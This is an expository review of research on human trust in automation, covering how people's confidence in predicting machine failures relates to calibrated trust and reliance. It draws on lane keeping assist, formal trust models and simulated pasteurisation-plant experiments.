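# Confidence in Predicting Automation Failures and Trust in Automation

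## What it means to trust a machine that sometimes fails

Research on trust in automation studies how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and whether they depend on them too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that introduced much of the vocabulary used in later work, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include autopilots, navigation systems and paper mill controllers. Nearly all such machines sometimes fail, and the people who use them form expectations, with more or less confidence, about when they will. Whether that confidence changes how people treat the machine is a separate question from whether it is justified, as the example of an ordinary car shows.

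Suppose a driver's car has lane keeping assist, which uses a camera to find the painted lines and steers to keep the car between them. The car wandered twice in her first year, both times on a country road where the paint had worn away. She concluded that lane keeping fails only on faded markings, so on fresh paint she now lets the car steer and pays less attention to the road. She could have picked up the same idea from consumer guidance. MyCarDoesWhat's *Lane Departure Warning* (2017) illustrates the limits of a lane system with a picture of a lane whose right-hand markings have faded.

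Her belief is partly true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed recordings from more than 60 car models and found that the three dominant single factors in lane keeping failures were faded markings, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp curves. In one recording, a car on a white road with white lines strayed 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, while a large truck was passing on the left. In another, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide in a sharp left-hand bend, probably because safety limits on steering torque or steering rate kept the system from turning the wheel fast enough. Repainting the lines would not have prevented that failure. Rain, glare and merging lanes also caused trouble. The driver knows one real cause of failure but has missed several others,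 and she feels no doubt.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system switched on or doing what it recommends. People conflate the two in everyday speech, and researchers have often done the same. Lee and See found that some authors treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the vulnerable state itself.

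They sorted these out with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver believes that lane keeping fails only on faded markings, so she feels at ease with the system on a freshly painted motorway. Because of that attitude, she intends to let the car steer while she looks for her exit, and she then holds the wheel loosely. Trust is an attitude in this framework, while her view of when the system fails and her certainty about it belong with her beliefs.

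Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. A driver may trust lane keeping and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on before the bend, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. She may also distrust it but use it because she is exhausted. Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", and they therefore object to treating trust as an intention or a behaviour. Whether a driver uses the automation also depends on her workload, her awareness of the situation and how well she thinks she steers, so a measure of trust based on use would reflect those too.

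Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well on the task without ever judging whether the advice is correct. Similarly, if a driver never takes the wheel on a road where the system happens never to fail, her perfect record doesn't show what she would do on a road where it does.

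Some philosophers draw the line between trust and reliance elsewhere. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes a usage in which people merely rely on inanimate objects and trust only things they believe have intentions, so that a failure feels like betrayal. This view is somewhat persuasive for machines that talk, but the paper itself adopts Lee and See's definition. That definition works well enough for lane keeping, because the driver has something to lose and cannot be certain of the outcome, whether or not she would feel betrayed by a failure.

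### Too much and too little

The standard terms for bad reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or bias their decisions towards its output. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they named false alarms as a common cause. They also used the term abuse for designers and managers who automate a job without considering the effect on the people who do the rest of it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

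The driver closely fits Lee and See's description of misuse, in which people inadvertently violate a critical assumption of the automation. Lane keeping relies on the assumptions that the lines stand out from the road surface and that the steering can follow the bends. She violates both without knowing that they exist.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. These attitudes tend to produce misuse and disuse respectively, but a researcher cannot simply infer the attitude from the behaviour. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces both misuse and disuse to errors of recognition, appraisal or action. For example, a driver may leave lane keeping off because she does not know the car has it, because she underrates it, or because she likes driving, even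 though she correctly judges that it would steer better than she does tonight. All three are cases of disuse, but only the driver who underrates the system undertrusts it.

### How trust can fit or fail to fit

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. A driver's trust is well calibrated if lane keeping works on nearly every road she takes and she trusts it about that much. A trust score alone therefore cannot show whether trust is appropriate. Wischnewski and her colleagues selected 96 experiments on calibrating trust from more than a thousand papers. They left out studies that merely compared trust with and without an explanation of the system's output, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is capable enough to justify it. None of the 96 was a field experiment, so all their evidence came from laboratories and online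 panels. This matters because drivers who trust automation put themselves at risk on real roads.

Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an update lets the system handle much sharper bends and the driver's trust barely changes, her trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Trust has high functional specificity when a person judges each function of a machine separately, as when the driver trusts her adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, but remains wary of lane keeping. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment. For example, the driver's trust falls as she drives into heavy rain and returns when the road dries.

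Lee and See illustrated calibration and resolution in a diagram that later authors have often borrowed. It plots a person's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. The region above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the region below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. The diagram shows resolution by comparing a range of capability with the corresponding range of trust. When resolution is good, the two ranges are equal. When it is poor, a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust, so people trust a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one.

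The diagram has no axis for specificity, so it can miss errors like those of the driver with the theory about paint. Suppose lane keeping holds the lane on 95 of every 100 stretches of road she drives, and she expects it to hold on 95. Her overall trust sits on the diagonal. But she expects all five failures on worn paint, when only two happen there and the other three happen on pale concrete or in tight bends, where she has stopped watching. Her trust even has a good deal of temporal specificity, since it rises and falls with the state of the markings, but it depends on only one of several cues that matter. For a person who must decide when to take the wheel, knowing where failures happen matters more than knowing the average rate.

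Her sense of where those places are comes from her mental model, the working picture a user has of what a system does, how it does it and where it stops working. Drivers seem to differ most in their understanding of where the system stops working. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research body, respondents with weak and strong understandings of driver assistance both tended to know the basic functions of adaptive cruise control, but they differed in their knowledge of its limitations.

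### Three meanings of "predictable failures"

Calling a machine's failures predictable can mean three different things. Failure regularity is how far the failures follow a pattern that a user could learn, regardless of how many failures there are. It depends on the machine and the environment it works in. Prediction accuracy is how often a user correctly predicts whether the machine will succeed or fail. Felt predictability is how confident the user is that they can tell when the machine will fail, whether or not they can.

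Regularity differs from reliability, which is the share of cases in which the system performs correctly. A lane keeping system that fails in every tight bend may fail often and still be very regular, while one that drops out once a month for no discernible reason is highly reliable but quite irregular. More experience helps a person predict the first system's failures but does little for predicting the second's. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) attributes the first kind of uncertainty to having seen too little and the second to randomness in the thing itself, which is why a person who understands a die perfectly still can't predict the next roll.

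Regularity, accuracy and felt predictability often rise together, but any of them can be high while the other two are low.

A system can behave regularly even though its user predicts it badly and knows this. Wang and his co-authors found that cars under lane keeping drift towards the outside of a bend, and that the drift grows roughly linearly with the sharpness of the curve. Curvature accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their data (R² = 0.673). A driver could learn this pattern, but someone who has just collected a hire car has not learned it, is bad at predicting how the car will handle bends, and would readily admit it.

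When failures are rare, a user can predict a system's performance with high accuracy even if the failures follow no pattern. If a system fails at random on 2 of every 100 stretches of road, a driver who always forecasts success will be right 98 times out of 100. But she will miss every failure, and if she is honest with herself, she won't claim to know when the next one is coming. The percentage of correct forecasts can therefore overstate how well people foresee failures, so an experimenter who wants to measure that ability has to count the failures separately from the successes.

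People can also feel that a system is predictable when they cannot predict its failures. A driver whose system drops out at random may notice that the last few faults came on cold mornings and decide that the cold causes them. She feels that she understands the car, but her forecasts of failure are no better than guesses. Schuff and his co-authors found a milder version of this in an experiment with a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. When they added random noise to the program, people got worse at forecasting its output but did not feel that it had become less predictable. Even so, how predictable the program felt bore some statistical relation to how well people forecast its output.

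The AAA Foundation's survey suggests that knowledge and confidence don't always go together among ordinary drivers either. A cluster analysis of the answers produced four groups: confident drivers with a weak mental model of the system, unconfident drivers with a weak model, and both confident and unconfident drivers with a strong one. This general confidence is not quite the same as felt predictability, but the woman with the theory about faded paint would fit in the first group. The drivers who understand the system well but doubt themselves are equally important evidence of the mismatch.

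Felt predictability, a person's confidence in predicting the machine's next failure, is easily confused with self-confidence, which in this literature means confidence in doing the task unaided. After eight hours on the road, a driver may be quite sure that lane keeping will struggle in the coming roadworks but leave it on because she trusts her own steering even less. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend towards the automatic controller. They also cite a study of a navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of finding their own way. An experimenter who sees a driver take the wheel before a bend has to ask about both kinds of confidence, because the driver may have foreseen a failure or may just think that she takes bends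 better than the car does.

Failures can be called predictable because they follow a pattern, because people can forecast them, or because people feel able to forecast them. Many studies measure only one of these, so their results cannot simply be pooled. Schuff and his colleagues observe that researchers have often tested how well people can forecast a system but have paid less attention to how predictable it feels. Other experimenters vary the faults and record trust without asking for forecasts. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large constant one, and that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. The first finding compares kinds of fault, and the second concerns what users know. If a laboratory study found higher trust where faults were regular, and a survey found higher trust among people who felt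 able to predict their system, the two results would not necessarily show the same effect. The people in the laboratory may never have noticed the pattern, and those in the survey may be sure of a pattern that does not exist.

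## Why theories expect predictable failures to matter

The expectation that people will trust a machine more if they can foresee its failures came from research on couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) argued that the basis of trust between partners changes as a relationship develops. In Lee and See's account of the theory, trust begins with predictability, or how well one partner can anticipate what the other will do. It then shifts to dependability, as consistent behaviour reveals what the other person is like, and finally to faith, a general judgement that one can rely on the other person.

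Behaviour can be predictable in this sense without being good. If a husband forgets every anniversary, his wife can predict that and plan around it, but she has little reason to trust him to remember the next one. The theory seems to assume that partners mostly welcome what they learn to expect of each other. That assumption is riskier with machines, which can fail often and in predictable ways.

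### From couples to machines

Muir (1987, 1994) argued that trust in automation develops through a similar series of stages. An operator who has just met an automatic pump controller would first want to know whether she can tell what it will do, and only later form a view of its general character. Muir and Moray (1996) accordingly expected predictability to be the best predictor of an operator's overall trust early on, with dependability and then faith taking over. They wrote trust as a sum:

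Trust = Predictability + Dependability + Faith

They later added competence, responsibility and reliability. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that it is unclear how to measure predictability, dependability and faith. Another problem is that if predictability simply adds to trust, an operator who can foresee that a pump will overflow every afternoon should trust the pump more for that reason alone. Muir's earlier work contained a possible remedy, a hypothetical regression that multiplied a user's expectations together as well as adding them. In such a model, expecting a machine to keep behaving as it does could raise trust in a competent machine but not in an incompetent one.

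Muir also separated trust from confidence. Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, quotes her argument that people can be more or less certain of a prediction, and that this certainty qualifies the prediction rather than being another name for trust. Researchers could therefore have separated prediction accuracy from felt predictability as early as 1994.

Muir and Moray tested the order of the stages and found the reverse of what they had expected. Faith mattered first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Their operators had read a description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of trust in its purpose. Lee and See reconcile this result with the theory by treating the three as levels of abstraction rather than stages. The levels differ in how far a judgement goes beyond observed behaviour, and which comes first depends on the information available. Partners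 usually see each other's behaviour before they know each other's motives, but a car buyer can read what lane keeping is for before driving the car. Lee and See note a similar pattern in temporary work groups, whose members have to trust each other before they have any history together.

This revision is sensible, but it weakens the original prediction. If trust depends on whatever information a person has, then predictability need not come first or matter most. It will matter when people have watched the machine long enough to form expectations about it, or when somebody has told them what to expect.

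### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See call their levels performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the user is following their intent. A machine has no intentions of its own, so trust at the level of purpose is a view about the people who made it.

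An expectation of failure can arise at any of these levels. The driver with the theory about faded paint based hers on performance, because she had seen the car wander twice. If she had known the process, that a camera finds the lines by their contrast with the road, she could have worked out that pale concrete would cause trouble too. If she had read in a manual that the makers designed the system for motorways, she could have expected trouble on country lanes in general, but she would not have learned what goes wrong there. The three kinds of knowledge might lead to the same prediction for a worn country road, but they lead to different predictions for roads she has never driven. Knowledge of the process should carry over best to those roads, if it is correct.

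Lee and See are not entirely consistent in how they classify predictability. Their text lists it under performance, with reliability and ability, but their table of earlier studies puts one author's "predictability" under process. The inconsistency is understandable, because a person can predict a machine either from having seen its pattern of behavior or from knowing what produces that pattern. Questionnaire items that cover only whether the machine is predictable will mix the two.

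People also draw inferences from one level to another, as the driver did when she saw two failures and inferred something about the camera. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what the person observes, and they note that trust resting on a single basis can be fragile. A swerve on fresh paint would therefore reduce her trust by more than a single failure otherwise would, because it would also discredit her account of how the system works.

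Expecting a failure can affect trust both before and after it happens. Beforehand, a driver who expects trouble on one stretch of road can trust the system less there without trusting it less elsewhere. Afterwards, her response depends partly on what she expected. Lee and See hold that trust depends heavily on how people respond emotionally when events confirm or violate their implicit expectations. They add that a mismatch between expectation and behaviour can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. An expected failure brings no surprise, and it may also do less damage because the driver was ready to take over. Lee and See write that trust can develop despite a systematic fault if the operator can find a strategy for controlling it, a claim they support partly with Muir and Moray's results on fault patterns.

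### How trust controls what people get to see

Trust and experience also affect each other over time. In Lee and See's model, beliefs affect trust, which affects reliance. Relying on the automation then lets a person observe how it behaves, which changes her beliefs. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they learn little about it and have no reason to start trusting it. People who trust it highly may watch it less, so their trust can keep growing even when the system makes occasional mistakes.

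This loop can amplify small differences in trust. Suppose two operators start with almost equal trust in a controller, and one switches it on while the other works by hand. The first sees it perform well and trusts it more, while the second never sees it work and may come to trust it less. Lee and See suggest this may explain why people using the same automation often differ so much, with some settling into fully automatic control and others into fully manual control.

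How much a person can learn about a machine without relying on it depends on what the machine does. An operator can check a system that highlights possible targets against the raw image, whether or not she follows its advice. But she can't see how an automatic controller would run a pump unless she lets it run the pump. Lane keeping is like the pump controller in this respect. A driver with a confident theory of when it fails will steer for herself where she expects trouble, so she never finds out whether the system would have kept the car in its lane, and she will look away where she expects no trouble, so she may miss a small drift towards the edge. She therefore gathers little evidence against her theory, and the more firmly she holds it, the less she gathers.

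Experiments on monitoring support part of this account. Lee and See cite studies in which people who had several other tasks besides watching a highly reliable system often missed its failures, while people whose only task was to watch detected almost all of them. The result held with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. One explanation is excessive trust. Another, which Lee and See take from Moray, is that people sensibly balance the effort of watching against the chance of a failure. On that view, looking away from a system that seldom fails is a reasonable choice that will sometimes turn out badly. However, the person's estimate of that chance still has to be right for the situation, and the driver who holds the paint theory greatly underestimates it in tight bends.

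Lee and See also mention exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves. This can break the loop, although it is safer for a driver to try it on an empty road.

### Trust in one situation at a time

Many mathematical models of trust have no place for an expectation of failure. Lee and Moray, whose volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after each trial, used the following equation, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report it:

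T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F records whether a fault occurred, and a is random noise. The letter t numbers the trials, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Trust in the current trial depends on trust in the previous one and on performance and faults in both. The equation accounts for the inertia of trust, but F(t) has the same value whether or not the operator expected the fault.

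A more recent model by Guo and Yang has the same limitation. It keeps two running totals, one that rises with each success and one that rises with each failure, and predicts trust as the first total divided by the sum of both. Suppose both totals start at 1, each success adds 1 and each failure adds 2, since bad experiences weigh more heavily. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the predicted trust is 91/112, or about 0.81, whether the failures came at random or all came in the rain. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that this model outperformed two older ones, including Lee and Moray's, on data from an earlier experiment. That result is little evidence about regularity, because Guo and Yang assume that the automation's ability stays the same across interactions, which rules out a machine that is good in one situation and poor in another.

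Another line of work ties trust to the particular situation. Lee and See take the idea of resolution from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). They also cite later work by Cohen that treats trust as a rational argument, in which a person develops grounds for a conclusion and defends them with evidence. If the conclusion is that an aid will be right this time, the grounds must include facts about the current case, such as the weather or the quality of the image. Trust then becomes a conditional judgement of how likely the aid is to be right in this situation, rather than in general. Lee and See think such analytic accounts help work out how much a person ought to trust, but probably overstate how much calculation people do.

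Itoh and Tanaka made the dependence on the situation explicit in a step function. They let *x* stand for an operating condition, such as a dry straight road, and *X* for the set of all possible conditions, which they ordered by difficulty. They then defined the conditions in which the automation is predictable (*P*), dependable (*D*) and worthy of faith (*F*), and wrote *UP*, *UD* and *UF* for the conditions outside each set. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the user's trust in condition *x* as:

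- t(x) = 1 if *x* is in *D*
- t(x) = 0 if *x* is in *UD* or *UF*
- t(x) = αₓ if *x* is in *UP*

αₓ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the user's personality and experience. A single trust rating is the average of t(x) over all conditions, or ∫t(x)dx divided by the size of *X*.

The formula as printed gives contradictory trust values, 0 and αₓ, to any condition outside both *D* and *P*, because such a condition falls under two lines. The model makes sense if each condition belongs to only one line. Trust is then 1 where the user expects the automation to work, 0 where she expects it to fail, and in between where she cannot tell.

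Suppose there are 100 equally common road conditions. One driver expects lane keeping to work in 80 of them (αₓ = 1) and to fail in 10 (αₓ = 0), and she is unsure about the other 10 (αₓ = 0.5). Her average trust is (80 + 0 + 5)/100 = 0.85. Another driver has no idea when the system will fail, and his αₓ is 0.85 in every condition. Both would report the same overall trust, but only the first driver knows in which conditions she wants to take the wheel.

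The model also implies that predictability can either raise or lower trust. Suppose the first driver studies her 10 doubtful conditions and finds that the system works in 8 of them and fails in 2. Their contribution to her total rises from 5 to 8, and her average trust rises to 0.88. But if she had started out more optimistic, with αₓ at 0.9, their contribution would have fallen from 9 to 8. Learning when a system fails should therefore raise the average trust of a cautious user and lower that of an optimistic one. Researchers could find either effect, or none, depending on whom they recruited.

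Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues fault the model for leaving out risk and for relying on faith and personality without saying how to measure them. A later model that they review, by Monir Rabby and others, makes the central idea even less clear, because in it "predictable" refers to a level of reliability. The model sorts robots into unpredictable, predictable, dependable and faithful regions by how well they perform relative to a person. A robot that dropped every red cube and nothing else would be easy to predict, but with enough red cubes it would be placed in the unpredictable region.

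### What accurate predictions are worth

Being able to predict an aid's failures can improve decisions, whatever its effect on trust. Suppose an inspector has to judge 100 welds as sound or cracked, with help from an aid that examines photographs. The aid is right about all 80 welds with clear photographs and about half of the 20 with blurred ones. If the inspector examines a weld herself, she is right 80% of the time, whether the photograph is clear or blurred.

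| What the inspector does | Expected correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Judges every weld herself | 80 |
| Always follows the aid | 80 + 10 = 90 |
| Follows the aid on clear photographs and judges the blurred ones herself | 80 + 16 = 96 |
| Judges 20 of the clear ones herself and follows the aid on the rest | 60 + 16 + 10 = 86 |

The inspector in the last row may be as confident as the one above her. Perhaps she saw the aid misjudge an aluminium weld and decided that it cannot handle aluminium, when the real cause was a blurred photograph. With this theory, she makes 4 fewer correct judgements than if she followed the aid blindly, and 10 fewer than if she knew the real pattern.

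If the aid's 10 errors instead fall at random, it is right 90% of the time on every weld, while she is right 80% of the time. Each weld she takes over lowers her expected score by 0.1, so no rule for choosing which welds to take over can raise it above 90. Because the aid is equally reliable in both cases, the extra 6 correct judgements in the earlier case came entirely from the regularity of its failures and her ability to recognise the conditions in which they happen.

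If all errors are equally bad, a user should rely on the aid when it is more likely to be right than she is. Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right, *u* the probability that the user is right alone, and *c* the loss from an error. Relying on the aid has an expected loss of c(1 − a), and deciding alone has an expected loss of c(1 − u). Relying on the aid is better when c(1 − a) < c(1 − u), which simplifies to a > u. The inspector's *u* is 0.8 for all photographs, so she should follow the aid on clear ones, where *a* is 1, and look for herself on blurred ones, where *a* is 0.5.

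The better choice can change when some errors cost more than others. If the aid's errors on blurred photographs are always rejections of sound welds, at a cost of 1 each, while the inspector's errors are acceptances of cracked ones, at a cost of 10, then following the aid costs 0.5 per weld on average and judging alone costs 2. She should therefore follow the aid even though it is less accurate. Saving the time she spends looking could also justify following the aid, even where she would do slightly better herself.

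Her predictions do not have to be perfect to be useful. Each blurred case she takes over gains 0.3 correct judgements on average, and each clear case loses 0.2. If she takes over *n* cases and a fraction *q* of them are really blurred, her expected score is

90 + n(0.5q − 0.2)

This exceeds 90 only when *q* is above 0.4. She can be wrong about more than half of the cases she picks and still score above 90, but picking at random gives a *q* of only 0.2 and puts her below 90. Her accuracy determines whether taking over helps or harms, while her confidence probably affects how many cases she takes over, and so the size of the benefit or harm. If she knows the pattern but is too unsure to act on it, she stays at 90.

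Inertia in her trust may also stop the inspector from acting on what she knows. In a model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, a person prefers the automation when her trust exceeds her self-confidence, and her trust moves only part of the way towards her latest belief about the automation's capability. Suppose the inspector's trust is 0.9 and her self-confidence is 0.8 when a blurred photograph appears, and she correctly believes that the aid has a 50% chance of being right. If her trust moves a tenth of the way towards that belief, it falls to 0.86 and she still follows the aid. She would take over only if her trust moved more than a quarter of the way in a single step. Accurate prediction therefore improves reliance only if trust has enough temporal specificity to keep up with the predictions, or if the user sets her general attitude aside and applies the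 rule.

### Whether prediction replaces trust or supports it

Lee and See say that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. They also report that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures. But predictability is a kind of understanding, and according to the theories in this section, it produces trust. This seems odd, because people need trust only when they lack understanding.

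One possible resolution is that good prediction replaces trust. An inspector who knows that the aid fails only on blurred photographs can follow that rule, and her general attitude to the aid hardly matters. Adams distinguishes confidence from trust in much the same way. On her account, a confidence judgement concerns a specific event and draws on past frequencies with little extrapolation, whereas trust involves a leap from the known to the unknown and arises only when something is at stake. "The aid will probably get this blurred photograph wrong" would be a statement of confidence.

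The other view is that good prediction gives people grounds for trust. Adams also argues that trust begins to develop as soon as people observe how someone behaves, and rejects the view that it rests on faith alone. The inspector can use her record of 100 welds to predict the next one only if it resembles them. When the factory buys a new camera or changes the alloy, she has to go beyond that record, and a good record gives her a reason to do so.

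Researchers could test both readings. If prediction replaces trust, a person's overall trust rating should become a weaker predictor of what she does in a particular case as she learns the pattern of failures. If prediction supports trust, people who can forecast a machine's failures well, and who find it good enough, should be more willing to rely on it in unfamiliar conditions. The most plausible view seems to be that both can be true of the same person. Even if the inspector knows the pattern perfectly, she still faces some uncertainty, because she knows that half of the aid's judgements on blurred photographs are wrong but doesn't know which half.

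The replacement reading has difficulty accounting for people whose confidence is misplaced. The driver on a freshly painted motorway feels no uncertainty about lane keeping, and might say that she doesn't trust it at all and simply knows what it will do. If trust required a feeling of uncertainty, she would be right, and the most overconfident users would count as the least trusting. Lee and See's definition avoids this result because it places the uncertainty in the situation. The system may fail at the next bend however certain she feels, so her attitude is trust, and it is overtrust if the system can't handle that bend.

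## Experiments with regular and irregular faults

Much of the laboratory evidence on patterns of faults comes from a simulated milk plant. Muir and Moray studied operators of this plant in the late 1980s, and John Lee and Moray used a similar simulation of an orange juice plant. Jieun Lee of the University of Tsukuba rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant to repeat their experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). She is not the Lee who wrote with Moray and with See.

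### The pasteurisation plant

In Jieun Lee's version, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. They set the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand. They can control the pump by hand, by typing in a target rate, or switch on an automatic controller that matches the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk.

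The pump could deliver exactly the rate requested, 10% more, or a rate that varied at random around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. If an operator asked for 20 litres per second, the first pump delivered 20, the second 22, and the third usually between 19.2 and 20.8. The display of the pump's rate could likewise be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random. Combining the three pumps with the three displays made nine plants. After at least eight training sessions, each operator controlled every plant for four runs. The operators knew that equipment problems might affect some of the plants, but not which ones or how.

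After each run the operators rated their overall trust in the pump by marking a line 100 millimetres long. They used the same scale to rate its display, its competence, how far they could count on it, and how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment. The computer recorded how long they left the pump on automatic, how often they changed its rate by hand, and how much of the milk they pasteurised. The experiment therefore measured trust and reliance independently, as Lee and See's definitions require.

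### How trust falls and recovers

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray tracked trust over time as faults appeared in their plant. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and rose again while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. The automation had not improved, so the operators must have changed. They might have learned to predict the fault, found a way to work around it, or stopped being alarmed by it.

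Lee and See combine the first two explanations. They distinguish chronic faults, such as a software bug, from acute ones, such as a breakdown that somebody repairs. Trust declines after an acute fault and recovers after the repair, but with a chronic fault it declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. In a real plant, operators usually learn to understand and accommodate a fault together, so it is hard to tell which restores trust.

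Trust also changes gradually. In the first experiment of *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a University of Illinois thesis, the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the effect largest straight after the fault and then diminishing. If a fault lowered trust by 20 points and half of the remaining loss disappeared with each trial after the repair, trust would be 10 points below its old level after one trial, 5 after two and 2.5 after three. But an operator who watches an engineer replace the broken part can revise her prediction at once, even if her trust takes several more trials to recover.

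Operators' distrust was fairly specific. According to the abstract of Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator who noticed an error in the pump's display might therefore distrust the pump as well, but would not distrust the heater. Lee and See report that in the 1992 experiment, the plant's level of performance mostly affected ratings of its performance, while a fault mostly affected ratings of its process, meaning how it works. A fault may therefore have made operators doubt their understanding of the plant as well as its output, though the ratings do not show what they expected it to do next.

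### Small variable faults and large constant ones

The best-known result in this literature, mentioned in the opening section, is that a small unpredictable fault reduces trust more than a large constant one. Lee and See cite Muir and Moray (1996) and Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) in support, but do not give the size of either fault or of the loss of trust. Muir and Moray do not mention this result in their abstract, where they emphasise that any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even one that had no effect on overall system performance. This suggests that operators are intolerant of faults in general, not just irregular ones.

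Lee and See also cite Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's finding that trust declines quite rapidly once reliability falls below about 90%. In other experiments the threshold was 70% or 60%. These figures are levels of reliability and don't measure how regular the faults were.

Jieun Lee reports that operators in Muir and Moray's original pump experiment came to trust the pump more over successive runs if it had no error or a constant error, but not if it had a variable error. She therefore predicted that variable errors would reduce trust more than constant ones in her own experiment, because operators would recognise a constant error and know what to expect from it.

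The table gives average trust and average performance scores, both out of 100, calculated from the means she reports for the nine plants.

| Where the fault was | Measure | No error | Constant error of 10% | Variable error of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Overall trust | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Pump | Performance score | 95.1 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| Display | Overall trust | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Display | Performance score | 93.5 | 94.4 | 92.8 |

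Faults in the pump had no significant overall effect on trust, though average trust was lowest with the constant fault. Trust also changed over time differently than in the original study. Trust in the pump with a variable error rose from 76.9 on the first run to 80.4 on the fourth, while trust in the pump with a constant error showed no reliable rise. This is weak evidence for a reversal of the original result, because although a conventional test found that the type of pump affected how trust changed over the runs (p = 0.04), a Bayesian analysis of the same data gave strong evidence against such an effect.

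The display results seem closer to the traditional claim. Operators trusted the pump significantly less when its display varied at random than when it was accurate. Trust in the pump with a constant display error fell in between, although that error was nominally five times as large as the typical random one. Scores hardly differed between the three displays, so lost milk is unlikely to explain the loss of trust. But the thesis reports no significant difference in trust between the constant-error display and either of the others.

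The sample was also small. Twelve male students took part, and Jieun Lee dropped three of them because they let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant. With nine people, an experiment can easily miss a real effect. She later repeated the task with male and female engineering students, and her results again differed from Muir and Moray's. She concluded that the type of fault has a relatively small effect on trust in tasks like this one.

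Her interviews suggest why making the fault constant did not increase trust. Nine of the twelve operators knew something was wrong but could not say how errors in the pump differed from errors in the display. Although the fault was perfectly regular, most of them do not seem to have worked out what it was. They may have had less chance to do so than Muir and Moray's operators. She set the normal pump rate at 20 litres per second, whereas a picture of the original plant shows 80, so a 10% error would have been 2 litres per second in her plant and 8 in theirs. Her operators also left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original. Someone who types in each target and watches what the pump delivers has a better chance of noticing that it always delivers too much.

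### Faults that cluster and faults that are spread out

Constant and variable errors differ in whether their size changes over time. Other experiments held the number of failures fixed and varied their timing. Itoh, Abe and Tanaka (1999), in *Trust in and use of automation*, compared malfunctions that occurred continuously with ones that occurred separately, then tested combinations of the two. They concluded that both trust and use depend on the pattern of malfunctions. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, made a similar comparison with the same total failure rate in both conditions. They looked at how long operators took to decide and how often operators intervened.

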